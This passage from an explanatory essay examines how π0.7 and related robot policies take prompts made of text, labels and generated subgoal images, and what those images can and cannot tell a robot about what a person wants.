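| Part | Example | What it settles | Source when the robot is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The overall goal | A person |
| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | The next step | A second policy or a person |
| Subgoal images | Up to three camera views | Where objects and grippers should be soon | An image-generating model |
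| Speed | 8000 | The length of the whole attempt, in steps | A fixed setting for each task |
| Quality | 5 | How well to do the task, from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | False | Whether this part of the attempt contains an error | Always "false" |
| Control mode | Joint | Whether to command the joints or the gripper's position | A setting for each task |

The task and subtask specify what to do, while the last four parts specify how to do it. The subgoal images specify some of both. The front camera's view mostly shows where the objects should end up, and the wrist cameras' views show what the grippers should do. For example, "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, but a wrist view can show it.

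In training, the speed label is the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. Most of the robots take 50 steps a second, so 8,000 steps last 160 seconds. When running the trained model, Ai and colleagues set the label to the 15th percentile of recording lengths for the task, so only 15% of the recordings are shorter. Someone who wanted the robot to work slowly could choose a higher number. But the label covers the whole attempt, so a user can't use it to ask the robot to pour the water slowly but hurry with the rest.

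The quality and mistake labels stay fixed when the robot is in use, so they carry no information about what a particular person wants. They matter because of their effect on training. Suppose 300 recordings of shirt folding are neat and 700 are sloppy, and the two kinds begin with different grasps. A policy that fits the data perfectly but receives only the instruction will start with the neat grasp 30% of the time. With quality labels, it can learn both grasps and use the neat one whenever the label is 5. The sloppy recordings are still useful because they can include crumpled shirts that never appear in the neat ones.

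Ai and colleagues tested this on T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, each time training one model with the labels and one without. With labels, the robot kept improving as they added recordings, even though the average quality fell. Without labels, adding recordings could make the robot worse. Both models in each pair learned from the same recordings, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

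In a separate test on laundry, espresso making and box building, leaving out the labels hurt performance on every task. It reduced successes per hour more than it reduced the success rate, probably because a policy without a speed label isn't steered toward the fast recordings.

### Learning to work with parts missing

Ai and colleagues left out parts of the prompt at random during training, so that the policy could later work from a subset of them:

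- Only 25% of the examples included subgoal images.
- Of the examples with images, 30% had no subtask text.
- In 15% of examples, the speed, quality and mistake labels were all missing. In the rest, each label was missing 5% of the time.
- The control mode was always present.

As a result, 17.5% of examples had both images and subtask text, and 7.5% had images without the text. About 73% had all three labels (0.85 × 0.95³).

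A picture of the near future makes the action much easier to predict, because the policy only has to find the movement that leads from the current image to the pictured one. Training went much faster with these pictures, so Ai and colleagues used them in only a quarter of the examples. A picture of the result also makes the subtask text nearly redundant, so a policy that always received a picture might learn to ignore the words, as some of the LIBERO policies did. Ai and colleagues dropped the subtask text only where a picture could replace it. When Fang and colleagues left out the subtask text without replacing it, π0.5 became worse at following instructions.

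Most of the real subgoal images were frames from up to four seconds later in the same recording, and the rest came from the end of the current subtask. The researchers also trained the policy on generated images so that it would learn to handle their flaws.

Leaving out the labels also lets the researchers exaggerate the labels' effect on the action in tasks that need dexterity, as Fang and colleagues did with instructions. This pushes the robot further towards fast, high-quality behaviour.

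### Pictures without new information

When the robot is in use, a second model with 14 billion parameters generates the subgoal images, so users don't have to photograph the desired result as they did with earlier goal-image policies. The model is based on BAGEL, which creates and edits pictures. It receives the current camera images, the subtask text and the labels, and generates images of the scene as it should look at the end of the subtask. It generates a new set whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't. Each set takes 1.25 seconds on four powerful chips, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

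According to Ai and colleagues, these pictures can often disambiguate the objective for the policy more clearly than an instruction can. But they can't reduce ambiguity about what the person wants. Let t be the task the person has in mind, v the camera images, l the text and labels, and g the generated picture. The image model has access only to v and l, so the picture doesn't depend on t in any other way:

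P(g | t, v, l) = P(g | v, l)

By Bayes' rule, it follows that

P(t | g, v, l) = P(t | v, l)

The probability of each task is therefore the same with the picture as without it.

In the example with two bins, "Put the cups away" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which bin the person means. Suppose the image model draws the cups in the left bin half the time and in the right bin half the time. A robot that follows the picture will choose the wrong bin half the time, as if it had guessed. A photograph from the person would have shown which bin they meant. The policy can't reliably tell generated images from real ones, and the real images in its training always showed what happened next, so it can act with full confidence on a guess. A robot that decides whether to ask a question by measuring the policy's uncertainty may then fail to ask when it needs to.

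The image model may guess better than the policy because it has learned from far more pictures. If most people keep cups in a cupboard, it can draw them there, which helps users who do the same. A person could also approve or reject the picture before the robot moves. Each answer would add up to 1 bit of new information, although checking a new picture every four seconds would be tiresome.

A guess is good enough for many details. Someone who wants the fridge open rarely cares how the robot grasps the handle, as long as the grasp works. The generated pictures still over-specify the task, as photographs do. But each new picture starts from the current scene, so the robot probably has less reason than RT-Goal-Image did to keep correcting small differences.

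Image models can also get a clear instruction wrong. In *Generative Tutorial*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Google image models a photograph of a workspace and an instruction for a single action. Of the 86 resulting pictures, 67 had at least one problem. When the instruction was to add a matcha mixture to the milk, one picture showed everything in the matcha glass and an empty milk bowl. The newer, lighter model had more problems than the older one, 69 compared with 49.

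Wu and colleagues wanted pictures to guide people, who can use their own judgement when a picture looks wrong. In a study with 24 participants, people did better work with generated pictures and videos of their own workspace than with clips from online tutorials, even though the generated material contained errors. A robot may follow a picture even when it is wrong. But π0.7's image model may make fewer mistakes, because it was trained on robot recordings and depicts only the next subtask.

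### Where the pictures helped

The results for π0.7 suggest that generated pictures help mainly with grounding. π0.7 and the earlier models all handled ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than the earlier models on unusual ones, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", and better still with generated pictures. The pictures probably helped because the image model had learned what people eat soup with and could turn an unfamiliar description into a scene for the policy to aim for. If there is only one spoon on the table, both instructions fit the same task, so the pictures can't have helped by resolving an ambiguity.

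π0.7 did about equally well with and without subgoal images on short new tasks with simple instructions, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or spinning a desk fan.

Two tests required the robot to reverse a familiar task. In the training data, clearing a table meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the "reverse bussing" test, the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub, with one point for each item. A robot that did the usual task would score zero. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6.

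The other test was to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, when the researchers had only collected data for the opposite direction. The generated pictures were critical for success, even though the instruction was clear. The policy had probably learned to associate this scene strongly with the usual movements. The image model could draw the plate in the fridge, partly because it was trained on web images, and the policy had learned to follow such pictures closely. But the scoring could make partial success look better than it was. Four of the six points were for opening and closing the two doors, which the usual task also involves, and only two were for moving the plate in the right direction.

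These tests also show that a policy can sometimes follow an instruction that conflicts with what its training data usually shows in a scene, even without training on the reversed task. The policy trained on all four LIBERO suites couldn't do this in the Object suite. π0.7 may have managed it because its training was far more varied. But Ai and colleagues acknowledge they can't be sure which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. They put success at 60% to 80% on apparently new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar ones.

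### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues also had π0.7 fold shirts with two UR5e arms, which are larger and heavier than the arms in its laundry recordings. None of the training data showed UR5e arms folding laundry. On the smaller robot, human operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 approached the cloth from directly above, which suits the longer arms better. Generated pictures improved the folding considerably, perhaps because they showed a grasp and cloth arrangement that the new robot could achieve. The person asking for a folded shirt doesn't specify details like the grasp and doesn't mind the robot choosing them.

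With these pictures, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and earned 85.6% of the possible points for progress. Ten expert operators, who controlled the same arms remotely, succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the points. They had an average of 375 hours of experience with various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. Each had three attempts and no practice. (In 30 attempts, 24 successes would be 80.0%, so the paper must have calculated the 80.6% in some other way.)

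With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well they would do after an hour of practice.

### When a person coaches the robot

A person can add information by supplying the subtasks. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes asking the robot to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". The robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the air fryer.

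The original instruction already made the goal clear, so the coaching mostly supplied knowledge the robot lacked. But a coach can also resolve ambiguity, for example by saying "the left bin" when the robot reaches for the one on the right.

The researchers later used instructions from such coaching sessions to train the policy that chooses the subtasks. On five tasks, the robot then did roughly as well alone as it had with a coach. It may already have had some relevant training data, since a long search turned up two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and related recordings from an outside dataset.

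### Commands at several levels of detail

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, took a different approach two months before π0.7. Their Steerable Policies receive one command at a time, always as text, but its level of detail can vary:

1. A whole task: "put the carrot in the pot"
2. A subtask: "reach for the carrot"
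3. A movement: "move left"
4. A path for the gripper, as a list of positions in the camera image
5. A point in the image, as in "grasp the object at [x, y]"
6. A combination of these

The researchers started with 38,000 task labels from an existing dataset. They used other AI models to divide the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and write nearly two million commands for them. During training, they paired each camera image with a randomly chosen command that fitted it.

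To test the policy with good commands, the researchers had a person watch the robot and change the command as needed, at most once every two seconds. When the person could use any style of command, the success rate was nearly 100%. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, and movements worked best for tasks that involved spatial relations. Whole-task and subtask commands were never the best choice overall but were reliable for familiar steps. These results measure how well the policy responds to continuous guidance, which is much more work for the person than giving a single instruction.

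Pointing at an object can solve two problems. If the robot doesn't know the word "aubergine", pointing at one avoids the grounding failure. If there are two bananas on the table and the person wants the one on the right, the person can resolve the ambiguity by pointing at it. But if another model chooses the point and the instruction doesn't specify which banana, the point is a guess, as a generated picture would be.

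Chen and colleagues also let Gemini 3.0, a vision-language model, choose the commands based on the task, the current image, and earlier commands and images. When a point command sent the robot to the wrong banana, Gemini instead told it to move towards the right side of the table. On multi-step tasks, this system did better than one in which Gemini could give only subtasks. The corrections helped when Gemini had correctly identified what the robot should do and the robot had done something else, but they can't reveal a preference that the person never expressed.

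### Newer systems with mixed prompts

In *WorldScape Policy 2.0*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that accepts instructions for a whole task or a single step, along with goal images, video demonstrations or both. A goal image can come from a person doing the task in front of another camera, so the policy has to identify which parts of the picture matter. A real robot stacked blocks successfully in 12 of 20 attempts with a goal image and 14 of 20 with a video. The difference is too small to show that the video conveyed more, and the researchers didn't test the two together on this task.

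*Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives the policy an instruction and a predicted image for each subtask, much like π0.7. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) uses a text-to-image model to build a bank of images for each instruction, so users don't have to supply any.

In *PILOT* (2026), a video model turns the instruction into a series of subgoal images, and a planner searches for actions that lead to them, starting from the actions π0 outputs. This system succeeded 68.8% of the time on four real tasks, compared with 13.8% for the same version of π0 by itself. The planner contributed to this gain, so it can't be attributed to the subgoal images alone. PILOT can fail when the robot has no way to reach a generated subgoal. Even when a subgoal is feasible, a policy may not reach it, as *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) points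 out.

*GEMS* (2026) addresses errors in the generated images, such as objects in the wrong place. It compares each generated subgoal with states from the robot's past experience and, depending on how closely they match, uses either the stored state or the generated one. This could correct a cup that the image model has drawn slightly out of position. But if the robot has put cups in both bins before, a subgoal showing the cup in the wrong bin will match its experience as well as one showing it in the right bin.
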